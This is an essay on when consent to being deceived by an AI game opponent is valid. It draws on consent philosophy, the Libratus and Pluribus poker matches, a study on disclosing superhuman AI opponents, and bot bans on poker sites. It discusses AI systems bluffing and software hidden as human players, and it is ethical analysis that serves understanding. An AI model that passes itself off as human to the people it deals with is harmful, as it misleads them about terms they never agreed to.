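# When consent to being deceived by an AI opponent is valid

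## What it means to consent to an opponent's deception

Some games work only if the players mislead one another. In poker, players bet on cards their opponents cannot see, and a competent player sometimes bets on weak cards as if they were strong. In the board game Diplomacy, players make alliances in private talks and are free to break them. On the usual view, nobody has a grievance afterwards because everybody consented. Computer programs now play both games as well as strong human players, and some have played people who did not know they were facing software. Whether this view applies to those people depends on what consent is and how much a person must know to give it, and philosophers disagree about both.

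In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Players take turns to bet, and a player who faces a bet must either match it (call) or give up the hand and any money she has already put in (fold). The bets go into a pot. If several players stay to the end, they show their cards and the best hand wins. If everyone but one has folded, that player takes the pot and need not show anything. A casino or online site usually keeps a small share of each pot as its fee, called the rake. Suppose the pot is $100 and Ben, whose cards are worthless, bets $80. Ana has a modest pair, which would have won, but she folds. Ben has won the pot, including some of Ana's money, with a bluff, a bet that the rules allow and that he made to give her a false belief about his cards.

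Ana may be annoyed, but Ben has not wronged her. He would have if he had sold her a car and misled her just as skilfully about a faulty gearbox. Yet commerce and poker both permit some deceptions and forbid others. In *Deception and Consent*, a survey of the literature, the philosopher Tom Dougherty notes that a customer may play down her interest in leasing a car, and the owner may mislead her about the lowest price he would accept, and they can still reach a valid agreement. But the owner may not deceive her about critical features of the car, and she may not pay in counterfeit money.

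### Deception, consent and software

Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Concealment alone does not meet this definition. Ben conceals his cards by holding them face down, but he deceives only when he bets. Silence that merely leaves an existing mistake in place is not deception either, which matters a good deal when a player mistakenly believes the opponent is a person.

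The definition is hard to apply to software because it requires deception to be intentional. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, holds that AI systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive; they optimise with whatever options their designers leave open. One could conclude that a poker program never deceives anybody, even though Ana would still lose the pot. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) avoids the problem with a definition that mentions neither beliefs nor intentions. It compares the actual game with a version in which the target can see the hidden fact. Roughly, one player has an incentive to deceive another about a fact when his strategy changes what she does, when it would lose that influence if she could see the fact, and when seeing the fact would make her act differently.

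The main part of that test is what the target would do if she could see what is hidden from her. Ben's bluff fits, since Ana would have called if he had shown her his cards. The test also covers a case that the ordinary definition handles badly. If Ana is experienced, she does not believe that Ben has a strong hand. She believes, correctly, that he bets like this mostly with good cards and occasionally with bad ones, and she folds on the odds. She would clearly have decided differently if she had seen his cards, even though it is hard to identify a false belief that she held. This functional sense of deception is the useful one for software, where any intention to deceive belongs to the people who built the program or entered it in the game.

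To consent, in the sense used here, is to waive a right. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) defines morally valid consent as the consent someone needs to avoid violating a right of the person who gives it. Dougherty writes about sex, but he argues from general claims about rights over one's person and property, which also apply to poker. Valid consent requires more than agreement, since a very drunk person can agree without giving it. It is also specific. A customer who lets a hairdresser touch her hair keeps her rights over the rest of her body. A person who gives consent can typically withdraw it at any point.

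### Whether anyone can agree to a lie

According to one Kantian argument, nobody can consent to being lied to, because consent must be informed, and a victim who knew the truth could not be deceived by the lie. Alan Strudler, in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, replies that if somebody asks permission to tell one lie in the next five minutes, the listener can agree and still be deceived, because she does not know which statement it will be. He also points to a parlour game, Liar, Liar, in which players score by telling false stories about their own lives. Ana similarly agreed to bluffing in general, without knowing whether this particular bet was a bluff.

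A player who sits down to a game may never have said that she agrees to be deceived. Albert Carr's 1968 essay on bluffing in business assumes that this does not matter. It argues that business resembles poker, where everyone knows that the players bluff, so a bluff within the rules is not a moral failing. Later writers have mostly rejected the essay. Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), a study of professions such as law and politics whose members claim permission to do to opponents what would otherwise be wrong, shows the problem clearly. Applbaum lists pairs of claims that people tend to confuse. For example, politicians may expect their opponents to slander them without consenting to it, and the rules of politics may permit slander even if fairness among the players does not. In each pair, the weaker claim may well be true but justifies little, while the stronger claim would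 justify much if it were true.

Dougherty similarly argues that if impersonating people's spouses became common, the victims would be less surprised but just as wronged. How often people commit a wrong has no bearing on whether anyone has agreed to it. Someone who has read that poker sites are full of bots expects bots, but has not yet agreed to play against them.

Rules don't supply the missing permission by themselves either. Applbaum writes that "institutions and the roles they create ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions", and he is also unconvinced by attempts to rename the act. A lawyer who deliberately causes a false belief has done so whatever the profession calls it, and the same goes for a poker player who calls a bluff "just a bet". Applbaum thinks that arguments from consent either fail to justify sharp tactics or need strict conditions that are seldom met in practice. To his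 own surprise, he finds more promise in fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should carry their share of its burdens. On this principle, Ana can hardly object to Ben's bluffing, because she wins pots by bluffing too.

Fair play is harder to apply when the bluffer is software. A customer who runs a bot with his own money at least risks losing it. When the game's operator runs the bot, the operator also sets the terms and collects the fee, and it is not obvious that the operator and the player bear equal burdens.

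Strudler goes further and abandons consent as a defence of lying in negotiation. He imagines a puritan, Paolo, who announces at a poker game that he does not consent to any lies. The other players laugh, and he joins anyway. Paolo has not consented, yet it seems fine to bluff him. Strudler's explanation is that Paolo knowingly and voluntarily assumed the risk of being bluffed, and that it is fair for him to bear that risk because the others should not have to change their game to suit him. This looks right about Paolo, and it means that consent is not the only possible defence of a bluff. But it does little to defend anyone who hides the nature of the game, because a person cannot knowingly run a risk she has never heard of. Strudler himself withholds the defence when the deceived party is naive or when the lie concerns a material part of the deal.

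Thomas Carson's 1993 article on bluffing argues that a negotiator may usually misstate her position if she has good reason to think that the other side is doing the same, but usually not otherwise. *The Moral Poker Face* puts the general point in terms of what people know, since poker players know that bluffing is part of the game while people in everyday situations generally lack that knowledge. Rovatsos applies this to machines, arguing that human players must know that opponents can bluff them and should know that an AI opponent can too.

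### Deception inside the game and about the game

None of this yet distinguishes Ben's bluffing from his marking the cards. Kathleen Pearson's 1973 article on sportsmanship offers a way to do so by separating strategic from definitional deception. Strategic deception is part of the contest, as when a footballer feints left and goes right. Definitional deception happens when someone has agreed to take part in one activity and deliberately engages in another, as when a runner takes a banned drug before a race that the others believe to be clean. Ben's bluff is strategic because it is a deception within the game of poker. Marking the cards is definitional because it deceives Ana about the game itself, as would having a partner across the table secretly signal what she holds.

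When Ana agrees to play poker, she consents to bluffs but not to marked cards. She accepted the risk of being bluffed in a game where nobody else sees her cards and everyone plays for themselves, so her consent does not apply if those conditions do not hold. She can also defend herself against bluffs by calling more often, but no bet protects her from a marked deck, because she would first have to suspect that she is playing a different game.

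The line between deception that players accept and deception they don't is less clear than the examples suggest. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* recounts a poker hand that nearly ended in a fistfight when a player nicknamed Mountain Mike went for another, The-G, who had broken no formal rule but had told a lie that the article judges out of bounds even in poker. So the adversarial frame, the shared understanding that opponents may mislead each other within limits, can permit less than the rulebook does. *Deception in Sport* (2014) argues that Pearson's two categories leave some features of sporting deception unaccounted for. An opponent who is secretly software can be similarly hard to classify. If the rules ban bots, using one is cheating, like marking cards, and the player hasn't consented to it. If the rules are silent, someone has to judge whether the player's consent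 depended on the opponent being a person.

### Which mistakes cancel consent

Dougherty argues that any mistake invalidates consent if it hides a deal-breaker, which is a feature of the encounter that the person opposes, all things considered, rather than merely dislikes. Suppose someone lets a friend dye his hair chestnut brown, and the friend uses pink dye while concealing the colour. He did not consent to the pink dye. Or suppose Aisha asks to leave her dog in a flat whose owner loathes Chihuahuas, tells him it is a Great Dane, and leaves a Chihuahua. She can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to admit her dog, because he agreed only to a Great Dane.

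Dougherty calls the principle behind these cases the Intentions Thesis: "The rights that we waive are the rights that we intend to waive." Intentions have limits, many of them unspoken. Someone who intends to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she never thinks of rabies. Similarly, a player's agreement to face opponents could exclude some kinds of opponent she never thought of excluding.

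On the narrower view, only mistakes about the nature of the act cancel consent. This view descends from the legal distinction between fraud in the factum, which misrepresents the act itself, and fraud in the inducement, which misrepresents something peripheral that makes the act attractive. In cases about sex, courts have typically limited fraud in the factum to deceptions such as impersonation or passing off sex as a medical procedure. Many people's moral intuitions follow roughly the same pattern. *Not What I Agreed To* describes deceptions about identity, condom use, interests and tastes, and observes that many people would call the first two incompatible with real consent and the last two regrettable but still consensual. Robert Jubb, in *Consent and Deception*, defends grading deceptions by seriousness, in sex and elsewhere, and denies that deception must seriously undermine consent.

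Dougherty attacks the narrower view by asking who decides which features belong to the nature of the act. If an objective ranking of what ought to matter to people decides, it overrides the choices that consent is there to protect. If each person decides for herself, then whatever would have changed her decision is central for her, which is the deal-breaker view again. His critics respond with awkward cases. In one, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, and says Candace seems to have done nothing bad because her innocent ignorance excuses her. A real weakness of this reply is that it makes consent fail in a great many harmless transactions, which then have to be excused.

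Money changes hands in poker, and the distinction between factum and inducement matters little in dealings over property. Dougherty notes that a fraudulent inducement typically leaves such an exchange legally void. Someone who defends a hidden AI opponent on the ground that the game was "still poker" is therefore applying to property a distinction that lawyers mostly don't use there, and taking it from the area of law where critics have attacked it most.

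On the deal-breaker view, a player's mistaken belief that the opponent is a person invalidates consent if the player would have refused to play a bot. Carla plays online to sharpen her game and would be happy to practise against a program, so her mistake doesn't invalidate her consent. Dev plays because he likes outwitting people and would have quit had he known, so his mistake does, even though the same bot makes the same bets against both of them. On the narrower view, the answer depends on how the act is described. Dev got what he agreed to if the act is playing poker by these rules, but not if it is a contest between people.

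Dougherty discusses Heidi Hurd's puzzle about a woman who sleeps with an impostor, thinking he is Robert Redford. She intends to sleep with the man in front of her and to sleep with Redford, but she does only the first. Dev similarly intends to play whoever is in seat three and to play a human. The first intention does not settle whether he consented, because he would have it whether or not he did.

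Not knowing every customer's deal-breakers is a fair excuse for an operator that has made no effort to hide anything, but a poor one for an operator that disguises its software because some customers might leave. In a similar example from Dougherty, Aisha does not know how the flat's owner feels about Chihuahuas and lies about the breed just in case. If he does mind, she cannot claim that he gave permission.

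The source of the false belief also matters. Dougherty distinguishes two kinds of theory. On awareness-first theories, valid consent depends on what the person knows. If Dev lacked the required knowledge, his consent fails, whether the operator lied to him, kept quiet or was itself mistaken. On duty-first theories, it depends on what the other party owed him. An operator that advertised "real players" has failed a duty and has no valid consent, while one that said nothing lacks valid consent only if it had a duty to disclose. Awareness-first theories are simpler, but they imply that an innocent mistake undermines consent as much as fraud does, which many people find hard to accept. Duty-first theories avoid that implication but have to specify which duties count, and most of the disagreement about AI opponents is over those duties.

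### Validity, fairness and prudence

People who complain about AI opponents often treat three separate questions as one: whether the player's consent is valid, whether the game is fair, and whether it is wise to play.

A game can be fair even if a player hasn't consented to it. Suppose a hidden bot plays exactly as well as the average customer and sees only its own cards. Nobody at the table has an edge, but Dev still hasn't agreed to play against it. Two adults can also validly agree to an unfair game, such as one in which Ben sees an extra card. Consent is also distinct from prudence. If two equally good players contest a hundred pots of $100 and the site takes a 5 per cent rake from each, the site collects $500 and each player loses $250 on average. Playing may be foolish, but that doesn't make their consent less valid, and they may simply enjoy the game.

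The distinction matters because losing a bankroll does not settle any of the three questions, though it can look like evidence on all of them. A player who lost heavily to an opponent she knew was a program may have been unwise. If the program was disguised, she may have a complaint even if she won.

### Four proposed conditions

Applbaum thinks consent to deception must meet stringent conditions. Four candidate conditions come up repeatedly when the opponent is an AI: common knowledge of the rules, disclosure that the opponent is an AI, comparable capability, and freedom to exit.

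Common knowledge, in the technical sense, requires that everyone knows the rules, that everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The condition is meant to ensure that players know what their opponents may do. A beginner who understands that people bluff seems able to consent without any beliefs about what others believe. But unless Ben knows that Ana knows about bluffing, he has no ground for treating her presence at the table as permission. Little seems to depend on the levels above that. When one player is software, the people responsible for it must have this knowledge, since it would be odd to make Ana's consent depend on what a program knows.

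Disclosure is meant to ensure that players know what kind of opponent they face. It can be a general notice that some opponents may be software, or an individual notice that this one is. The best argument against requiring either comes from poker's own customs. Online players use nicknames, and they don't have to reveal that they are professionals or have studied with a coach. On this argument, if the rules fix what an opponent may do, it shouldn't matter what the opponent is. A defender of disclosure can reply that players expected they might face a strong human stranger when they sat down, but might not have expected a program. Whether they did depends on the site, the year and the player, so the reply is stronger in some places than in others. People can also agree to less than full information, as volunteers do in experiments that depend on keeping something from them.

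The demand for comparable capability is meant to ensure a real contest, in which neither side far outclasses the other. But amateurs who play grandmasters at chess lose every game and have consented to each one, and this objection is strong enough to put the whole condition in doubt. Inequality of skill seems to be a matter of fairness or prudence rather than consent. It would undermine consent if the weaker player didn't know about it, but then the problem is a lack of information, which disclosure could fix. Comparable capability is a separate condition only if some mismatch would invalidate consent even when everyone is fully aware of it.

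Freedom to leave should ensure that anyone who stays is still willing to play. Because consent is revocable, Ana's agreement at eight o'clock does not bind her at midnight, provided that she can leave at a bearable cost. Some cost is part of the game, since she forfeits the chips she has bet whenever she folds, and a tournament entry fee is usually gone once play begins. The more serious problem is that freedom to leave does not help someone who sees no reason to use it. Dev could have left the hidden bot's table at any moment, but he stayed because he thought he was playing a person, so his staying is no evidence that he was willing to play a machine.

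## Poker professionals against a known AI: Libratus and Pluribus

Unlike Dev, the professionals who faced the poker programs Libratus in 2017 and Pluribus in 2019 knew they were playing a machine. They had agreed to it beforehand, they knew the rules thoroughly, and the organisers paid them to play. If anyone's consent to an AI's bluffs is valid, theirs should be. Because they were so well informed and still lost, the two matches are good cases for asking how much a player must know about her opponent's strategy, and whether she can consent to play an opponent much stronger than she is.

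### The matches

Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards are dealt over four rounds of betting, and a player may bet any amount up to all her chips. Libratus played the two-player version, called heads-up. Brown and Sandholm (2017), computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, tested it against four heads-up specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, and reported the result in *Science*. The match lasted 20 days in January 2017 and covered 120,000 hands. The four men shared a prize pool of $200,000. Each got at least $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how far each had outperformed the worst of the four. None of them risked his own money, and the chips were used only to keep score.

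Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, here $100, so the humans lost $14.70 a hand on average. That comes to about $1.76 million over the match, which agrees with the final lead of $1,766,250 in chips announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. All four players lost individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, so a result this lopsided would be very unlikely between equal sides. Their calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only roughly true when both sides adapt, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

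Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reported on Pluribus, a program that plays against five opponents at once. In one format, a single copy of Pluribus played five humans at a time from a pool of 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. The professionals played 10,000 hands over 12 days for a share of $50,000, earning at least 40 cents a hand and up to $1.60 if they did well. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. Pluribus won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

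These margins are less certain than the word "superhuman" suggests. A standard error of 25 on a win rate of 48 gives a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to about 97. The result counts as significant (p = 0.028) because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was profitable. They had already removed much of the luck with a statistical method that discounts winnings due to good cards. Ferguson's loss, 25 with a standard error of 20, could easily be chance. Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of the game, played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus after the paper was submitted. He lost 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from breaking even, according to figures in gwern's *Pluribus*, a Reddit post that collects the researchers' statements. Libratus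 clearly outclassed the people it played, while Pluribus probably outclassed most of its opponents.

Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated cost about $144, and Brown wrote at the time that making a superhuman poker bot had become quite inexpensive. The pair published an outline of the main algorithms but withheld the full code because people play poker for money. Nobody who meets a poker program in 2025 or 2026 can safely assume that it is weak. Neither Libratus nor Pluribus was a language model, and neither learned from human games, so a general-purpose language model's poor play at cards doesn't show that a program built for poker is weak. Libratus and Pluribus could bluff only with bets. Language models matter more in games where players talk, such as Diplomacy, in which a program like Cicero can also persuade other players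 as it negotiates.

### What the players knew about the seats

The Libratus match was billed as "Brains vs. AI" and played one-on-one, so each human knew the opponent was the AI. In a public question-and-answer session, the program's two developers said they had agreed with the players that Libratus would ignore timing tells, the information people reveal by thinking for a long time before acting (No-Limit-AI, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). The humans could still use any timing tells they noticed in Libratus's play.

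The evidence about what players were told is a little less clear for Pluribus. Elias and Ferguson each played with the program in all the other seats. In the mixed games, each participant had a fixed alias, and the humans did not know which of their colleagues they were facing. The main text of the paper explains the aliases but not whether anyone told the players which one belonged to Pluribus. Lu (2019), in *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold ’Em poker*, quotes Brown as saying, "We made no effort to hide who the bot was." He added that its style gave it away, since it played its first few actions in a round instantly while a person typically takes a few seconds. An operator could make no effort to hide a bot and some customers might still not know about it. But gwern also copies a more definite answer that Brown gave on another forum, that the players knew they were playing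 a bot and knew which player it was. That is second-hand, though nothing contradicts it, and Les told Lu that knowing the seat let the humans try to trick the program. The players therefore had the information an individual notice would give, whether or not they formally received one.

The professionals accepted that the organisers would use aliases to hide the other humans' identities. Lu reports that this was meant to deter people who knew each other from ganging up on Pluribus. Hiding who sits where is evidently compatible with consent when the players know that it is happening and why.

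### A bluff that survives disclosure

Nobody programmed either system to bluff. Libratus learned by playing simulated hands against itself. After each hand, it calculated how much better or worse the alternatives to its decisions would have done and added the result to a running total for each action, called regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Full-scale heads-up poker has about 10 to the power of 161 decision points, too many to work through, so Libratus first solved a simplified version that, for instance, treated bets of $100 and $101 as the same. During play, it filled in the detail for the current situation. Betting on some weak hands turned out to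 be profitable, so the resulting strategy includes bluffs.

For example, suppose the pot is $100, all the cards are out, and Ben bets $100. Ana's hand beats all of his bluffs and loses to all of his strong hands. If she calls, she risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus Ben's bet. If one in three of Ben's bets is a bluff, then over three calls she wins $200 once and loses $100 twice, on average, and breaks even. Folding also costs her nothing further, so she can't gain against this rate of bluffing either way.

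Ben faces a similar calculation about her. A bluff wins him the $100 pot if she folds and costs him $100 if she calls. If she calls half the time, his bluffs earn nothing on average, the same as giving up the hand.

It may seem odd that anyone would bother to bluff if bluffs earn nothing. The answer is that they make the strong hands pay. Suppose that over an evening Ben makes 20 of these bets with strong hands and 10 with nothing:

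| What Ana does | Ben's 20 strong bets earn | His 10 bluffs earn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Calls half the time | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Always calls | $4,000 | −$1,000 | $3,000 |

If Ben never bluffed and Ana knew it, she would fold every time and he would make only $2,000. Bluffing earns him $1,000 more, even if he tells Ana at the start of the evening that one in three of these bets is a bluff. He only has to hide which hand he holds this time, and the rules of poker already entitle him to do that.

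This extends Strudler's reply to the Kantian argument. Ana can know exactly how often Ben will bluff, not just that he will, and still be unable to tell a bluff from a bet on a strong hand. Likewise, a site could publish its bot's complete strategy, and if that strategy were a true equilibrium, the bot's bluffs would work just as well as before.

The same arithmetic applies to real hands, though they are messier. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs against Loeliger's king and ten of diamonds. Pluribus bet $800 and then $2,400, each time with some chance of improving, and Loeliger called both bets. The last card didn't improve Pluribus's hand, but it bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200. Loeliger had a pair of kings and folded the winning hand. Calling would have meant risking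 $6,550 to win $13,750, which breaks even if about 32 per cent of such bets are bluffs. Folding was therefore not a mistake if Pluribus was bluffing at around that rate.

Libratus only approximates an equilibrium, so a perfect opponent who knew its strategy could still exploit it. In games with more than two players, the guarantee no longer holds. If six players each compute an equilibrium strategy separately, the six strategies together may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm instead defend Pluribus by pointing to its relatively steady performance over 10,000 hands, which suggests that the humans found no weakness they could use. According to a newspaper account that gwern quotes, Elias had found weaknesses in an earlier version, including that it bluffed too often, before the researchers modified and retrained it.

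### Bluffing at a known weakness

Now suppose that Ana is timid and folds 70 per cent of the time. Each of Ben's bluffs wins $100 seven times in ten and loses $100 three times in ten, for an average profit of $40. If he sticks to his 10 bluffs, he still makes $3,000 in total. The bluffs bring in $400, and his 20 strong bets bring in only $2,600 because she calls fewer of them.

To profit from her timidity, he has to bluff more often. If he bluffs 40 times instead of 10, the bluffs earn $1,600 and his total rises to $4,200. But two in three of his bets are now bluffs, and if Ana found out, she would call every bet. He would then make $4,000 on the strong hands and lose $4,000 on the bluffs. Exploitative bluffing therefore depends on Ana being wrong about how often he bluffs, while balanced bluffing deceives her only about the cards.

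Libratus and Pluribus mostly did not exploit their opponents' weaknesses. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not respond to its opponents' habits. Libratus's developers say that it did no exploiting "to a first approximation". It did use the humans' play to decide what to work on overnight, typically computing responses to three bet sizes that they had favoured and its strategy lacked, but most of these repairs would have helped against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm concede that one variant, which assumed that opponents would mainly use the bet size in question, could count as exploitative. They allowed it only against opponents who used that size most of the time.

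The reasons for this restraint were practical. A player who departs from equilibrium to attack a weakness becomes open to attack in turn, as Ben's 40 bluffs show, and the existing methods needed more hands than a match provides. A program facing thousands of weak players, with years of records on each, would have less reason to hold back. This raises the question of whether someone who consents to balanced bluffing has also consented to bluffing aimed at their weaknesses.

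Human poker suggests that she has. Good players have always looked for opponents who fold too much and then bluffed them more. Les told Lu that the professionals' idea against the software was to "push the AI, try everything you can to find a weakness". Michael Gagliano, another of the 13, told Hernandez that wearing down tired and stressed opponents is a big part of the game. On the principle of fair play that Applbaum favours, a player who does all this can hardly object when a program does it to him. Ana's play also reveals how often she folds, and she can change that.

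But agreeing to be exploited at the table doesn't mean agreeing to exploitation with any kind of information. The developers described using timing tells as a form of exploitation, and they and the players settled in advance who could use them. This shows that serious players regarded the program's sources of information as part of the terms. It doesn't prove that using timing tells without an agreement would have been wrong, since humans use them on each other all the time. But software could measure every pause to the millisecond over years of play, while a human opponent notices a few hesitations over an evening.

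Ana's consent to poker probably covers an opponent's use of only what she could expect it to know. If a program works out from an evening's hands that she folds too often, her consent covers that. Her consent doesn't cover the use of a record of the cards she folded face down, because she agreed to a game in which nobody sees those cards. Cases such as a purchased database of her past hands are less clear, and depend largely on whether the site allows it and whether its customers know. The difficulty in those cases is what she hasn't been told about the terms, and the opponent's adapting to her is not in itself an objection.

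### Whether the sides must be comparable

It already seemed doubtful that valid consent requires the two sides to be comparably capable. The two matches make this requirement seem more doubtful, though it has some merit.

The case for requiring a real contest starts from reciprocity. Ana puts up with Ben's bluffs because she can bluff him back. Against a program she cannot outplay, she seems to give something up and get nothing in return. Les told Hernandez that it felt very hopeless and there seemed to be nothing he could do to win. One might say that an agreement to be deceived in a contest no longer holds when there is no real contest.

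However, the arithmetic is evidence against this. A balanced player facing a pot-sized bet calls half the time and folds half the time. So when Ana makes a pot-sized bluff against a program that plays this way, she wins the pot about half the time, often against a better hand. Her bluffs don't make money on average, but she also wins plenty of ordinary hands. She can't expect to profit overall, but neither can most people who play poker for money, especially after the rake.

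A more serious problem for the parity requirement is that it would also rule out much of human poker. Pluribus won about $480 from its opponents for every 100 hands, and Brown told Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that this is roughly what elite professionals aim to win from weaker players. If a skill gap of that size invalidates consent, professionals have always bluffed weaker players without permission. Someone could accept that conclusion, but it seems much more plausible that an amateur who knowingly sits down with a professional has agreed to be bluffed by a better player. She may play to learn, to have a story to tell, or because she overrates her luck.

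The professionals' own behaviour also suggests that being likely to lose doesn't make consent invalid. When the 2017 match began, no program had ever beaten top players at heads-up no-limit, so the four men may well have expected to win. But in 2019 all four came back to play the successor of a program that had beaten each of them. It would be strange to tell Les that his consent was invalid the second time because he was going to lose, when he knew better than almost anyone how likely that was. The organisers were paying him, and he stood to lose only time, so we can't infer much from his case about someone who stakes her savings. But the worry about her would be that she is being imprudent or can't afford to stop, and it would arise just as much if her opponent were a human professional.

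If valid consent does not require parity, one might conclude that an opponent's capability affects only fairness. Gagliano complained to Hernandez that the program had a "ridiculously unfair advantage" because it doesn't get tired or hungry and has no emotions to deal with, but he did not deny that he had agreed to play it. Designers can reduce such an advantage with handicaps, which don't change whether the player's consent is valid. The Libratus team ignored timing tells, and DeepMind limited how fast its StarCraft program AlphaStar could act.

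But this view goes too far in the other direction, as the pool hustler shows. Pool is a game of skill with nothing hidden on the table. A hustler plays a stranger at $20 a game, misses easy shots, loses a few times, then suggests playing for $500 and starts to play properly. He breaks no rule of pool, yet the stranger has a grievance beyond unfairness. He agreed to the $500 game because the hustler had deliberately led him to think they were about equal, and he would have refused if he had known better. On Dougherty's deal-breaker view, his consent fails. It also fails on a duty-first theory, because the hustler had at least a duty not to deliberately cause his mistake. In Pearson's terms, the missed shots come close to definitional deception, because they mislead the stranger about what sort of contest he has entered.

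If the hustler had said "I do this for a living, do you want to play for $500?" and the stranger had accepted, the stranger would have no complaint. The skill gap would be the same, so its size cannot be what spoils the stranger's consent. This supports a third view, that a player can consent despite the gap but must know about it.

That view must be applied carefully to poker, where misleading people about your ability is an accepted tactic. A player may show a foolish bluff early on so that opponents underestimate her later, and nobody has to disclose how good they are. So the knowledge required must be looser than an accurate estimate of each opponent's skill, such as a fair idea of the range of opponents one might meet. An amateur at an open table knows that some strangers are very good, and if one of them takes all her money, she has met a risk she accepted. The stranger in the pool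 hall had been deliberately led to think he had ruled that risk out.

A player can know that her opponent is a program without knowing how strong it is, because the label "bot" covers poker programs that range from hopeless to better than any human. Someone who remembers beating the computer in an old video game might even be encouraged to play by the label. She won't find out how strong the program is by playing it, either. In chess, the gap between a beginner and a strong program is obvious within a few moves, but in poker luck hides it. According to the researchers' announcement of Pluribus, quoted by gwern, top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck alone. An amateur could play a superhuman program every evening for a month, finish slightly ahead, and conclude that she was its equal.

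For poker at least, a useful disclosure would include some measure of the AI's strength, preferably in money. In a game with a $2 big blind, Libratus's margin over the specialists would be about $29 per 100 hands, and an ordinary player would presumably lose more. A person who has read that figure and plays anyway has consented to face a stronger opponent about as clearly as anyone does. The exceptions are people who cannot understand the figure, such as children, and their consent would be no more valid against a human expert.

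### Telling players that the opponent is superhuman

There is not much evidence on how people react to this kind of disclosure. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied these reactions in StarCraft II, a fast war game. In one condition the opponent was apparently at human level, in another it was superhuman but the player did not know, and in a third the player was explicitly told it was superhuman. Ratings from 1 to 5 measured how toxic, fair and trustworthy the opponent seemed. According to the abstract, disclosure could ease suspicion but also provoked frustration, and experienced players took it as confirmation that they could not win and settled for lesser goals.

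The paper's main results, including most of these reactions, come from synthetic personas, which are invented players with an assigned skill level and set habits of thought. An experimental version of Google's Gemini language model generated their answers. The 32 participants mentioned in the abstract were real players in a separate arm of the study, and the paper gives group averages for them without significance tests.

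Disclosure raised the personas' fairness ratings from 1.85 to 3.65 among the less skilled and from 1.55 to 3.45 among the experts. People, however, rated the superhuman opponent less fair when they were told about it. Novices gave it 3.50 without disclosure and 2.20 with it, intermediate players 4.25 and 2.67, and experts 3.75 and 3.00. Human novices and experts trusted the opponent more when they knew what it was, but intermediate players trusted it less.

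Neither set of numbers is strong evidence. Thirty-two people spread over three skill levels and three conditions makes fewer than four to a group, so one irritable player could move an average by half a point or more. The personas' ratings are precise, but they only measure what a language model writes when asked to imagine a StarCraft player. Chua and colleagues call these results preliminary and a source of hypotheses, and they found that the personas greatly exaggerated the toxicity that people reported. The paper also reports its persona data inconsistently, with disclosure lowering fairness by about 0.7 in one passage and raising it by almost two points in another.

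Even if the human averages reflect a real effect, they are a poor reason for an operator to keep quiet. Customers seem happier not knowing, but successful concealment would produce favourable ratings too. The pool hustler's victim would probably also have rated him as fair before the stakes went up. If anything, the drop in ratings after disclosure suggests that players care about an opponent's superhuman ability, so it may be a material fact for some of them. To find out, someone would have to ask players whether they would have turned the match down if they had known.

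## Online poker sites that ban bots

Les, Elias and the other professionals knew that they were playing a program. Customers of the large online poker sites have good reason to believe that they never are, because the sites ban bots, yet some customers play against bots all the same. A player-run bot is software that a customer leaves at the table in his place, keeping whatever it wins. (Bots that the operator itself enters, as the games company Papaya Gaming did, raise different problems.)

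A bot on a poker site that bans bots might never make an illegal bet. It sees only its own cards, and its bluffs would be acceptable from a human player. If its owner wrongs the other players, it must be because of what those players believe about who is playing and on what terms.

### What the sites forbid

PokerStars' *Policy* (2015) on third-party tools bans anything that "plays without human intervention" or "reduces the requirement of a human playing". This includes even auto-folders, which fold bad hands for the player. PokerStars also bans software that gives advice on the hand in progress, but it lets tools report data and statistics. WPT Global prohibits "robots or any other external player assistance (EPAs) program". GGPoker's terms state, "Any decision made at the poker table must be made solely by you", and ACR Poker, formerly Americas Cardroom, used similar words in a statement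 of September 2026. Patrickson quotes all three sites in *AI Poker Bots*, written for VIP-Grinders, a website that earns commission from poker rooms.

PokerStars, WPT Global, GGPoker and ACR all ban both full automation and software that advises a human during play, which players call real-time assistance. PokerStars and WPT Global forbid kinds of tools, while GGPoker and ACR require players to make their own decisions. The second approach is broader because it also covers advice from people, such as a friend who looks over a player's shoulder and tells him to fold. RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games*, the policy of a smaller site, bans bots and real-time advice in a single rule.

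Patrickson notes that players can still study as much as they like between sessions with a solver, a program that calculates something close to equilibrium play for a given situation. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* calls for a site's terms to state clearly which types of software the site permits and prohibits.

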